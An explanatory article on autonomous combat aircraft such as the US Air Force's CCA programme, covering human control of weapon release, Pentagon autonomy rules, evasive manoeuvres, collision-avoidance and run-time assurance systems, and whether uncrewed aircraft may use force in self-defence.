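# Autonomous combat aircraft: evasive action, engagements with friendly aircraft, and command of mixed piloted and autonomous missions

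## What autonomous combat aircraft are and what they are allowed to do

An autonomous combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with nobody aboard whose software flies it and carries out tasks without continuous remote piloting. Air forces mostly want these aircraft to work with piloted fighters. The autonomous aircraft carry extra missiles and sensors, and a commander can send them where the risk to a crew would be too high. The US Air Force calls its version collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it ordered two types into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Both are jets, and prototypes of each have fired the AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile for attacking aircraft too far away to see.

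Older machines share some of these features. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper has a crew on the ground who fly it and fire its weapons over a satellite link. A cruise missile has no crew and steers itself over hundreds of kilometres, but planners normally choose its target before launch, and it is destroyed when it strikes. An autonomous combat aircraft steers itself like the missile, can receive new orders in flight like the Reaper, and returns to fly again. Air forces often describe it as attritable, which means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it, though they intend to reuse it. These categories overlap, since a Reaper can land itself and operators can redirect recent Tomahawk cruise missiles to a new target in flight. In practice they differ in how much steering a person has to do and in whether the decision to attack comes before take-off or during the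 flight.

### Flying, choosing a target and firing

Engineers divide the software of an autonomous combat aircraft into two parts. Flight autonomy flies the aircraft safely. It holds course and height, keeps the aircraft within the limits of its airframe and engine, and lands it. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a task. If a pilot orders two aircraft to guard a stretch of coast, mission autonomy determines where each should fly and point its radar, and how both should move when something appears.

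The US Air Force buys aircraft and their mission software separately. In February 2026 it said that its work with Shield AI, which makes mission software, showed that such software need not be tied to one airframe, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Mission autonomy software from Shield AI to support U.S. Air Force*. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned set of common standards, lets the service move a program from one company's aircraft to another's. People can therefore tell little from the airframe about what a collaborative combat aircraft will do, since two identical jets may behave differently on the same patrol if different companies wrote their mission software.

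However good its software is, an autonomous combat aircraft needs separate permissions to manoeuvre, choose a target and release a weapon. A commander can grant any of these without the others. The Phalanx gun on a warship, in its automatic mode, picks out incoming missiles and fires at them, but it is fixed to the ship. An unarmed reconnaissance drone may have complete freedom to manoeuvre.

The U.S. Air Force gives Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) wide freedom to manoeuvre but does not let them release weapons on their own. It stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator, who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. Taken literally, this means that a CCA that has lost its data link cannot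 shoot, because nobody can give the order.

The same announcement quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, as saying that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements agree if the sequence consists of the mechanical steps that follow a human decision, such as powering up the missile, passing it the target's position and ejecting it. They agree less well if a pilot could set the parameters in advance and let the aircraft fire at anything that met them. That would be pre-authorisation, in which a human gives a machine permission in advance to take a stated action when stated conditions are met. The Air Force has not publicly explained which it means, although its unqualified wording on weapon release better fits the first, narrower reading.

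The announcement also does not specify who chooses the target. If software selects an aircraft and labels it hostile, the person who approves the shot still decides whether to release the weapon, but may have left much of the choice of target to the software.

### One sortie from take-off to landing

No public source seems to describe a CCA combat sortie step by step, but reports of separate tests cover many of the steps. Suppose an F-22 fighter pilot and two CCAs have orders to guard a block of airspace against enemy fighters.

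Before the engines start, planners set the route, the boundaries of the patrol area, the fuel reserve, the weapons load and the action each aircraft should take if its data link fails. A person then orders the take-off, after which flight autonomy handles the controls. According to Anduril's statement, reported by Taylor (2025) in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*, the YFQ-44A followed a mission plan on its first test flights with no pilot at the stick while an operator stayed "on the loop". An operator on the loop watches and can step in, but does not have to approve each movement.

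Mission autonomy software adjusts the route on the way to the patrol area. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, first flew on a YFQ-44A in February 2026 and handled mission changes in flight, according to Taylor (2026) in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*. The company says it designed Hivemind to steer around moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with piloted aircraft. A person decides to change the plan, and the software finds a route that fits the new one.

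Once the CCAs are on patrol, the F-22 pilot gives them tasks and leaves the steering to the software. The pilot might, for example, tell them to search the northern half of the area, and the software would set their speed, height and spacing. UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*, citing a Defense News report, describes a test in autumn 2026 in which an F-22 pilot sent high-level directives to a YFQ-44A from the air. Orders need to be this brief because a fighter pilot has little attention to spare for flying other aircraft.

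When a CCA's radar picks up an unknown aircraft, the software turns successive radar returns into a track, a running estimate of the aircraft's position, course and speed. It can compare the track with reports from other aircraft and with any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that an aircraft answers to show it is friendly. A person must decide whether the contact is an enemy and whether to attack it. The published tests provide the least information about these decisions, because neither of the 2026 firings required anyone to identify a real aircraft of unknown allegiance.

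If the decision is to attack, the mission autonomy software moves the CCA to where its missile can reach the target, and may send the other CCA wide to cover an escape route. The operator then gives or refuses the order to fire. If the order is given, the aircraft receives it over the data link and launches the missile. Before the July firing, Air Force testers checked this sequence in simulation to make sure that the aircraft did exactly what the operator commanded. The Air Force has not said whether the operator in combat would be the pilot of the nearby fighter, a controller in a radar aircraft or someone on the ground.

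The missile has its own autonomy after launch. An AIM-120 flies most of the way on target data from the launching side, then switches on a small radar in its nose and homes in on the target without human help. Piloted fighters have fired it this way since the early 1990s. A CCA adds distance between the person who decides to fire and the aircraft that shoots.

The patrol ends when the operator calls it off or the aircraft reaches its fuel reserve, and the software then flies the aircraft back and lands it. Over perhaps two hours, a person has made few decisions: to launch, where to patrol, to treat a contact as hostile, to fire, and to return. The software has made thousands of smaller ones, some of which affected what the person saw when deciding whether to fire.

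### The American programme in December 2026

The June contracts came four months earlier than the Air Force had planned. The service did not disclose their value or how many aircraft each company will build. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade, and the long-term goal is roughly 1,000. UA.News gives an intermediate target of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. The fiscal 2027 budget request was the first to seek money for buying CCAs as well as developing them. It included $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million for advance procurement for the following year, and $1.37 billion for research and development.

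The Air Force has committed to the airframes but has not yet chosen the mission software that will select their tactics. Military Times reported that six companies hold places in a six-year pool, and that three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) immediately began the first of two six-month rounds of direct competition. The Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after committing to the airframes, and will pay the full licence fee only for software that gives pilots a useful combat capability.

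The first firing came in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in California. The missile had no live warhead and the target existed only as data, an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis of Military Times. Such a test shows that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly, that the aircraft receives the operator's command, and that the computer models of the launch match reality. It cannot show that the aircraft would find a real opponent that was jamming its radar and trying to hide, or that it would tell that opponent from a friend.

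Formation tactics followed on 26 October, when several CCAs under Hivemind's control flew as a group and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the flight in November without giving the number or type of aircraft. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company as claiming two firsts in three weeks, this flight and the one under an F-22 pilot's direction. Shield AI is competing for the software contract and has reason to present the flights well. Its claim is specific enough to take seriously as a report of what flew, but it contains no measure of how well the tactics worked, or against whom.

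The YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target, and became the first CCA to launch an air-to-air missile from an internal bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 1 December). Carrying the missile internally makes the aircraft harder to detect on radar but complicates the launch, because doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear of the airframe before its motor ignites. Both types are due to take part in Emerald Flag, an exercise in December, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The exercise should show better than the firings did how CCAs work beside the Air Force's existing aircraft.

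### Australia, Turkey and China

Aircraft from Australia and Turkey had hit flying targets before either American type fired a missile. In December 2025 Boeing announced that its MQ-28A Ghost Bat, developed in Australia with the Royal Australian Air Force, had destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. The Ghost Bat worked with a piloted Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft, and the authorisation to fire came from the E-7A. A few days earlier the Turkish manufacturer Baykar had announced that its Kızılelma had struck a jet-powered target with a Turkish radar-guided missile, the Gökdoğan. These shots demonstrate more than a launch at a digital target, since a sensor had to track a real object and the missile had to reach it. They show less about autonomy, because everyone on a test range knows in advance which aircraft is the target, and the companies' announcements do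 not give enough detail to work out how much of the engagement the software managed.

China has displayed uncrewed combat aircraft but documented little about them. It paraded several through Beijing in September 2025, and two months later its air force released footage of a GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, flying with piloted fighters. The footage shows only that the aircraft flew together. Chinese manufacturers also describe uncrewed wingmen that would carry air-to-air missiles and fight beside piloted fighters, but by the end of 2025 China had published no record of an air-to-air firing comparable to the Australian or Turkish ones.

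### The American rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's governing policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), sorts weapons by what they can do after a person has switched them on.

An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the original 2012 wording reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*. This class includes operator-supervised systems, which select and engage targets themselves while a human watches and can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.

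If a semi-autonomous CCA detected four enemy fighters, it would wait for an operator to designate one or more of them before shooting. An operator-supervised CCA would pick its own target and shoot unless the operator intervened in time. An unsupervised CCA would also pick its own target and shoot, with no operator able to stop it.

Software in a semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and even time the shot, as long as a person decides which targets to engage. The Air Force classes the CCA as semi-autonomous, but its promise that a human decides every release is stricter than that category requires. The service could relax the promise, for instance by letting the aircraft pick the moment to fire at a target the operator had already chosen, and the CCA would still be semi-autonomous under the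 directive.

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define a fixed level or require a human to approve each shot, though readers often assume it does. A commander might exercise judgement by approving a single missile launch or, more controversially, by deciding that any aircraft of a certain type in a certain block of airspace is a target for the next twenty minutes.

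The directive also requires realistic testing that includes opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions a person performs and which the machine performs.

Classification also determines who must approve a system. An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three very senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode are exempt from that review, as are certain operator-supervised systems for local defence. The separation of software from airframe complicates this review. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly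 a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. An update that let a CCA select and engage targets by itself would make it an autonomous weapon system and trigger the senior review, even though the aircraft would look the same from the outside.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no reissued text had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest publicly known.

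An unpublished revision is conceivable, because the Pentagon approved new doctrine on choosing military targets in April 2026 without announcing it. The change became known only when Bloomberg reporters saw the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while humans monitor it, and states that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This need not contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present.

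The order to hurry worried some in Congress. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

Specialists disagree about how much the definitions need to change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing categories and identifies the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as the larger problem. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues for a new definition that treats the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The CSIS argument has some force for mixed formations. If one aircraft detects a target, software on a second assigns the shot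 and a third fires, each may look semi-autonomous to an official who examines it alone, even though humans have quite a small part in the combined decision.

The directive governs how the Pentagon designs, approves and uses such weapons in general. Rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation that state when, where and against whom force may be used. A CCA's operator must follow both. Under US rules, either a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the evident threat of an imminent attack) can justify force in self-defence. A missile already flying towards a fighter is clearly a hostile act. Intent is harder to judge, because an aircraft that turns towards a formation and locks its radar on the leader may be about to fire, may be trying to identify the formation, or may be a friendly aircraft making a mistake.

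## When and how a pilotless aircraft takes evasive action

Evasive action is anything an aircraft does to protect itself without attacking. The aircraft can turn, descend, release decoys, jam the radar that is tracking it, or withdraw. The usual decoys are flares, which burn hot enough to draw off heat-seeking missiles, and chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that gives a radar a false target. The US rule that only a human may order a CCA to shoot still allows the aircraft to do nearly all of this on its own, because none of it releases a weapon. Jamming may be an exception. According to TWZ's 2022 article *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)*, the Air Force expected a human to decide on some non-explosive effects too, where they could seriously endanger bystanders.

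### From the warning to the rejoin

Evasion starts with a warning. A radar warning receiver detects a radar that has locked on to the aircraft, other sensors look for the heat or ultraviolet light of a missile's motor, and another aircraft may report a launch over the data link. Each of these can fail. A missile whose motor has burnt out gives off much less heat, and one guided by data from the launching side switches on its own radar only when it is close.

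The software then has to work out whether the missile threatens this aircraft or another one, and the missile's bearing is a useful clue. If the bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and aircraft are on a collision course. If it drifts steadily, the missile will probably pass by. A drone that reacts to every false alarm soon runs out of flares and is seldom where its lead expects it to be.

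The best manoeuvre depends on how far away the missile is. Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, divided the problem into three stages and trained a separate policy for each by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. When the missile is still some way off and not yet behind the aircraft, the first policy turns the aircraft until the missile is behind it. The second accelerates directly away to use up the missile's limited flying time. When the missile is near, the third turns the aircraft as hard as the airframe allows.

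The aircraft makes its hard turn last because a distant missile would have time to correct for it. At close range, the missile's speed is a disadvantage because the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second and pulling 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) turns with a radius of about 800 metres. A missile at 1,200 metres per second needs about 3,300 metres, even at 45 g. If the aircraft turns late enough, the missile cannot follow it.

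In simulation, the three policies together saved an F-16 in 80.89% of encounters, and in 85.06% when it detected the missile more than 8 kilometres away. The missiles flew at 800 to 1,400 metres per second and were first detected at 5 to 15 kilometres. Niu and colleagues assumed that the aircraft could observe or estimate the missile's position and velocity, which real warning systems struggle to do. The simulated aircraft also flew alone. Training rewarded it for its bank angle, pitch, speed and geometry relative to the missile, and took no account of a wingman, so a policy trained this way would do nothing to avoid turning into a friendly aircraft.

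A CCA that survives an attack still has to rejoin its formation. Suppose it flies away from a missile for 20 seconds at 300 metres per second while the formation continues in the opposite direction at 250. They end up 11 kilometres apart. If the CCA can then fly 50 metres per second faster than the formation, it needs more than three and a half minutes to catch up, not counting the turn. Before rejoining, it should check for damage, report its fuel and remaining weapons, and approach from a side that the lead has agreed to, because a fast jet closing on a formation from behind is a hazard even when everyone has identified it as friendly.

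### How collision avoidance differs from evading a missile

Collision-avoidance software can wait until the last moment, make one short manoeuvre and stop, because a hillside does not move and friendly aircraft can exchange their intended courses. This would be a poor defence against a missile. A missile keeps correcting its course towards the target, so the aircraft has to outlast it or out-turn it.

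The best-proven example of automatic evasive action is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16s and F-35s. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how it works. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, allows for errors in its position and in the map, and compares that path with a digital model of the terrain. When waiting any longer would bring the recovery too close to the ground, the autopilot takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then gives control back. Testers measured how many seconds longer the recovery could have waited and still cleared the ground. They began with a margin of at least four seconds and worked down to one and a half.

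Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system began recovering the aircraft as he regained consciousness. The pilot can override the system.

Avoiding another aircraft is harder, because both are moving and either may turn at any moment. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) describes Auto ACAS, a system that predicts 4.5 seconds ahead. Of its nine manoeuvres, seven roll the aircraft by a set amount and pull 5 g, one pushes the nose down, and one continues whatever the pilot was doing. Each aircraft computes the paths for three of the nine at a time and broadcasts them over a data link. Four aircraft have 81 possible combinations, and every aircraft scores them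 all and picks the one that keeps the group furthest apart.

The software surrounds each aircraft's predicted path with a cone that represents the uncertainty in that path. When two cones touch at the same place and time, both aircraft manoeuvre, usually for two or three seconds, and the pilots get control back once the aircraft are separating. If the cones already overlap, the software does nothing, since badly matched turns could cause a collision. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* contrasts this with the equipment on airliners, which aims to separate aircraft early. Training rules typically let fighters manoeuvre as close as 500 feet to each other, so an early warning would go off constantly.

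The air system has developed more slowly than the ground one. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flight-tested a combination of the two in 2017 but could not field it because it lacked a data link with enough speed and encryption. An American and British team was still developing a version for the F-35 in July 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). That version protects military aircraft only from each other, because they share no data link with civilian traffic. The 2012 design also had limits that matter for a CCA. Its designers meant it for training and did not require it on combat missions, and it switched itself off in close formation to avoid repeated interruptions.

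### Overruling a learned policy

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but it can supervise a controller that does. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats Auto GCAS as a case of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complicated controller and intervenes when necessary. The controller may be a person or a neural network, and the monitor works without information about how the controller reaches its commands.

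The monitor is attractive because engineers can check it much more thoroughly than the network. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, pointed out that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee what a network will do in the rest. He proposed calculating bounds on the network's output and proving that every encounter within stated limits ends safely. This works for a collision-avoidance network, which has a narrow job, but is unlikely to work soon for software that runs a whole air battle.

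Monitors differ in how forcefully they intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes filters, which alter a command slightly to keep it within limits, from switches, which replace it with a planned safety manoeuvre and then return control. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets a stated condition.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, reported flight tests of a monitor that blends the two sets of commands. It needs a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times a second the software calculates what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. Call that margin *h*. The aircraft then receives

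command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

and β is a constant that sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. If β is 1 and the margin is in seconds, a margin of three seconds gives the backup turn 5% of the control, one second gives it 37%, and at zero the backup has all of it. As the pilot turns away from the limit, *h* grows and control returns to the pilot.

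The team tested this in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on height, g and position. The monitor kept the aircraft inside the geofence (a boundary drawn on the map) and within the height limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The aircraft exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded less neatly than the modelled ones. It also bobbed up and down near the height limits as the pilot and the monitor gave opposing commands.

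These are good results for a first flight test on a full-sized aircraft, but the monitor was overriding a human pilot. The VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot, and the equation is the same for either. However, a learned policy may react oddly when its commands stop having their usual effect, especially if it trained without the monitor. Singletary and colleagues list avoidance of nearby aircraft as future work.

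Evasive action can also conflict with flight limits in a way that training ranges don't reveal. If a missile is closing and the evasion policy commands a dive below the minimum altitude, a monitor that enforces that limit will keep the aircraft where the missile can reach it. This is right if the limit keeps the aircraft from hitting a mountain, which would be no better than being hit by the missile, but the monitor should allow the dive if the limit is only there to keep test flights orderly. Engineers have to decide which limits always apply and which can be relaxed during a missile warning, and someone with authority over the mission should approve the list.

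### Learned avoidance and close flight in 2026

In two papers from 2026, a learned system carries out the avoidance itself. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at Turkish Aerospace to keep a simulated jet trainer from hitting the ground. A grid of 16 by 16 imaginary beams measures the distance to the terrain ahead, and a neural network condenses the readings for the controller. The policy loses 250 points for hitting the ground, which equals the most it can earn, and it earns nothing for level flight while the beams show a collision within ten seconds. The company's own experts judged that the widest grid gave the best escapes. The paper reports no success rate, and the policy was not tested on a real aircraft, so there is little reason yet to replace the conventional system with it.

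In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) tested their policy on real racing drones that weigh 220 grams. Up to four drones raced around an indoor track at up to 22 metres per second, in some races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The team had trained the policy in simulation against varied opponents, including older versions of itself and drones that did not react to the other drones.

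When three drones raced Schaepper, the policy completed on average 92% of the race distance and he completed 58%. The drones never touched him in those races, though one did in the one-against-one series. He was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up, so the comparison somewhat overstates how safely the drones flew relative to him. In simulated races, policies trained in the league had half as many collisions as policies that had trained alone. Completion fell to 56% when eight drones raced together, twice the number in training.

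In simulation, four policies that had trained only with one another avoided collisions almost perfectly, because each had settled into its own line round the track. When a policy from such a group raced against copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60%. The policies had learned their partners' habits rather than how to avoid aircraft in general. CCAs in one formation may carry mission software from different companies, so a policy that flies safely beside copies of itself must also be tested beside the other companies' policies.

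These drones flew in much easier conditions than jets do. A motion-capture system gave every drone the exact positions of the others, and a crash destroyed only a few hundred grams of plastic and metal. Jets have to estimate each other's positions from sensors and data links that an enemy may be jamming. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft flew with piloted fighters in September, with actual teaming trials still to come. In October, a YFQ-44A flew under an F-22 pilot's direction, but the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres it performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Neither event is public evidence that a CCA can dodge a missile beside a piloted jet without hitting the jet.

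### What should come first

An evasive turn can protect one thing and endanger another, so the software needs a ranking of what to protect. A sensible default puts people outside the fight first, then the piloted aircraft, then the mission, and finally the pilotless aircraft itself.

The engineers behind Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS used a different order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Turner and colleagues explain that preventing collisions comes last because pilots reject a system that keeps interfering, and partial protection they accept saves more of them than a complete system they won't use.

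Much of that reasoning doesn't apply when nobody is aboard. A CCA can give way earlier and by a wider margin than a fighter pilot would tolerate. This interferes somewhat with the CCA's task but leaves the piloted aircraft undisturbed. The version of Auto ACAS that flew in 2003 already had a mode in which uncrewed aircraft avoid piloted ones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*.

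However, the default order cannot be absolute, and the size of each risk has to count as well as its place in the order. If the smallest risk to anyone on the ground outweighed every military purpose, no armed aircraft would take off. The mission may also be protecting people. A CCA guarding a city against cruise missiles may do more harm by leaving than its wreckage would do by falling on the city.

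In an example with invented numbers, an F-22 leads one CCA, and a missile is closing on the CCA. If the CCA holds its position, it has a 20% chance of surviving and the F-22 has a 5% risk of being lost. If the CCA evades, its chance of surviving rises to 70%, but it leaves a gap in the formation's cover that raises the F-22's risk to 15%.

Evading therefore saves half a drone on average but loses a tenth of a lead. If *D* is the value of the drone and *L* the value of the lead, including its pilot, evasion is worth it only when 0.5*D* is greater than 0.1*L*, that is, when the lead is worth less than five drones. If the fighter costs four times as much as the drone, the CCA should evade when we count only hardware, but it should stay once we value the pilot's life at more than the price of one more drone.

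If the CCA flies far enough from the lead, the lead's risk is 5% whether or not the CCA turns. Evading then saves half a drone on average without adding to the lead's risk, so the CCA should evade however little it is worth, unless the turn would wreck the mission or endanger someone else.

The answer depends heavily on how much evasion adds to the lead's risk, which nobody will know well. If it adds one percentage point instead of ten, the break-even value rises from five drones to fifty. No software can estimate the danger to another aircraft that precisely in the few seconds available. Losing the drone may also expose the lead to the next missile, which a calculation limited to the first missile leaves out.

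A rule that the CCA must never add to the lead's risk would forbid it to save itself even when evading added only a one-in-a-million risk to the lead. Some people will still object to weighing a pilot against a machine at all. A commander could set the trade-off before take-off in a form that software can follow, for instance by letting a CCA evade freely beyond a stated distance from the lead and only in assigned directions within that distance.

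### Should a cheap aircraft always accept its own loss?

These aircraft should sometimes try to save themselves, even though air forces call them attritable. But a commander can more freely decide whether to risk a drone than a piloted aircraft. Major General Scott Jobe told reporters, including TWZ's, in 2022 that air combat can force a choice for or against one's own survival, and that this is a bad position for a pilot.

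In *Clarity and Consequence* (Lieber Institute, 2025), an essay on the law of armed conflict, Davit Khachatryan also argues that an autonomous wingman that flies ahead and draws fire spares the pilot from defensive manoeuvres, which leaves time to check the target and look for civilians. He adds that the pilot will then be legally expected to take more care and will have less excuse for a mistake. He wants realistic trials to demonstrate the benefit. If it is real, a drone that retreats at the first warning provides less of it.

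All this supports taking more risks with the drone, but not always letting it be destroyed. An attritable aircraft is still meant to be reused, and if it never tried to survive, it would be an expensive single-use weapon.

Losses quickly deplete a small fleet. The Air Force expects to have roughly 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. If each flew once a day without replacements and 5% were lost on each sortie, 54 would remain after 20 days. At 2%, 100 would remain. Evasion that cut the loss rate from 5% to 2% would therefore save 46 aircraft over those 20 days.

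The missiles a CCA still carries also affect the calculation. A fully loaded CCA may be the only aircraft within reach of the next attacker, and if it is lost, its missiles are lost too. If a loaded CCA is worth one and a half empty ones, the break-even in the example moves from five empty drones to seven and a half. A CCA that has fired all its missiles is less worth protecting, although it can still act as a sensor or decoy and fly again the next day.

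The risk of capture can be a reason for or against an evasive maneuver. Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011, and a CCA that comes down in enemy territory could give away its radar, its coatings and perhaps its software. This is a reason to avoid being shot down there, but also a reason not to evade by flying deeper into enemy airspace. A badly damaged CCA might do better to ditch in deep water than to attempt a long flight home over hostile ground.

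The strongest objection to a blanket rule is that wreckage can hurt people who have no part in the fight. Without air resistance, debris from an aircraft hit at 10,000 metres while flying at 250 metres per second would fall for about 45 seconds and land about 11 kilometres further on. Air resistance would shorten that distance somewhat. A CCA can accept a hit over open sea without harming anyone below, but over a city the debris could kill people, so even a cheap aircraft should evade there, or at least steer so that the debris falls elsewhere. A missile that misses may also come down on the city, so moving the whole encounter away is better than dodging overhead.

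### A sudden turn seen from the next aircraft

Evasive action can also endanger friendly aircraft nearby. If two jets are flying 500 feet apart and one breaks towards the other in a level 5 g turn, it crosses the gap about two and a half seconds after it has banked. The other pilot may not have seen a missile or expect the turn. The 2012 version of Auto ACAS would not have helped in the closest formations, because it switched itself off there.

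Pilots in formation avoid colliding during evasive turns by agreeing beforehand who breaks which way and by calling out on the radio. Planners can likewise assign a CCA a sector to turn into, and the CCA can send its intended direction in a short data-link message as it begins to move. The monitor can also treat each wingman's predicted path as a limit the CCA must not cross. If a missile comes from one side and the lead is on the other, a monitor that protects the lead absolutely may leave the CCA able only to climb, dive or be hit. The people who set that limit should know that they have put the lead's safety ahead of the CCA's survival.

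Edwards Air Force Base's *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* describes trials of the collision avoidance system during formation flight and advanced rejoins. Aircraft approach each other deliberately in these maneuvers, so the software has to distinguish a normal approach from an imminent collision.

From a distance, an evading CCA may look like an attacker. For example, a CCA that reverses course to escape a missile from ahead accelerates towards the friendly fighters following 30 kilometres behind. Their radars show a fast jet that has turned to face them. If it is dropping flares, a pilot may mistake the flash for a missile launch, and if it is jamming, it may block the signals that would have identified it. The data link may have failed in the same attack, so the pilots may not know why the CCA turned. When several turns would protect it about equally well, a CCA should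 therefore choose one that does not point it at its own side, and its lead should warn the aircraft behind.

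## Whether an aircraft with nobody aboard may use force to protect itself

An aircraft that cannot dodge, jam or outrun an attacker may survive only if someone destroys the attacker first. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Herb Lin (2016), a security researcher at Stanford, asked whether anyone has the authority to do that when nobody is aboard the aircraft. For example, if a fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to guide a missile, illuminates an armed drone, may the drone's operator destroy the radar? Lin did not answer the question, but he expected the answer to depend on circumstances and thought that someone would have to interpret or rewrite the rules of engagement as drones spread.

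An aircraft with a pilot aboard would often be allowed to use force to protect itself. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues Standing Rules of Engagement for American forces. Lin explains that under these rules, a US military aircraft may have the right to fire at a radar that illuminates it, using a missile that homes in on the radar's signal.

Most of the 2005 edition is secret, but its self-defence paragraph is public. It gives unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Individual service members may also defend themselves, but their commander can limit this because the rules treat self-defence by a member of a unit as part of unit self-defence. Both kinds of self-defence extend to other American forces nearby. The paragraph does not mention equipment, so it leaves open whether a commander must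 defend a drone as part of the unit.

A radar lock alone does not establish that even a piloted aircraft may use force. According to Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, a commander must judge whether an attack is imminent from all the known facts, which are often incomplete and contradictory. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and it must stop when the hostile act or intent ends. Many countries' rules allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or would be unreasonable, and a commander who has time should give a warning first. A pilot who can turn away from the radar may therefore have no justification for destroying it.

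### Klein's argument that an empty aircraft has no self to defend

John Klein, a US Navy officer, answered Lin's question more than a decade before Lin asked it, when the Predator was the only armed drone in American service. In *The Problematic Nexus*, Klein argued that the "self" in unit self-defence means one or more people, not equipment. He concluded that an uncrewed aircraft has no inherent right of self-defence, because it has no person aboard and an attack on it puts nobody in physical danger. Klein acknowledged that his reading of "self" was open to debate and described the conclusion as his own view.

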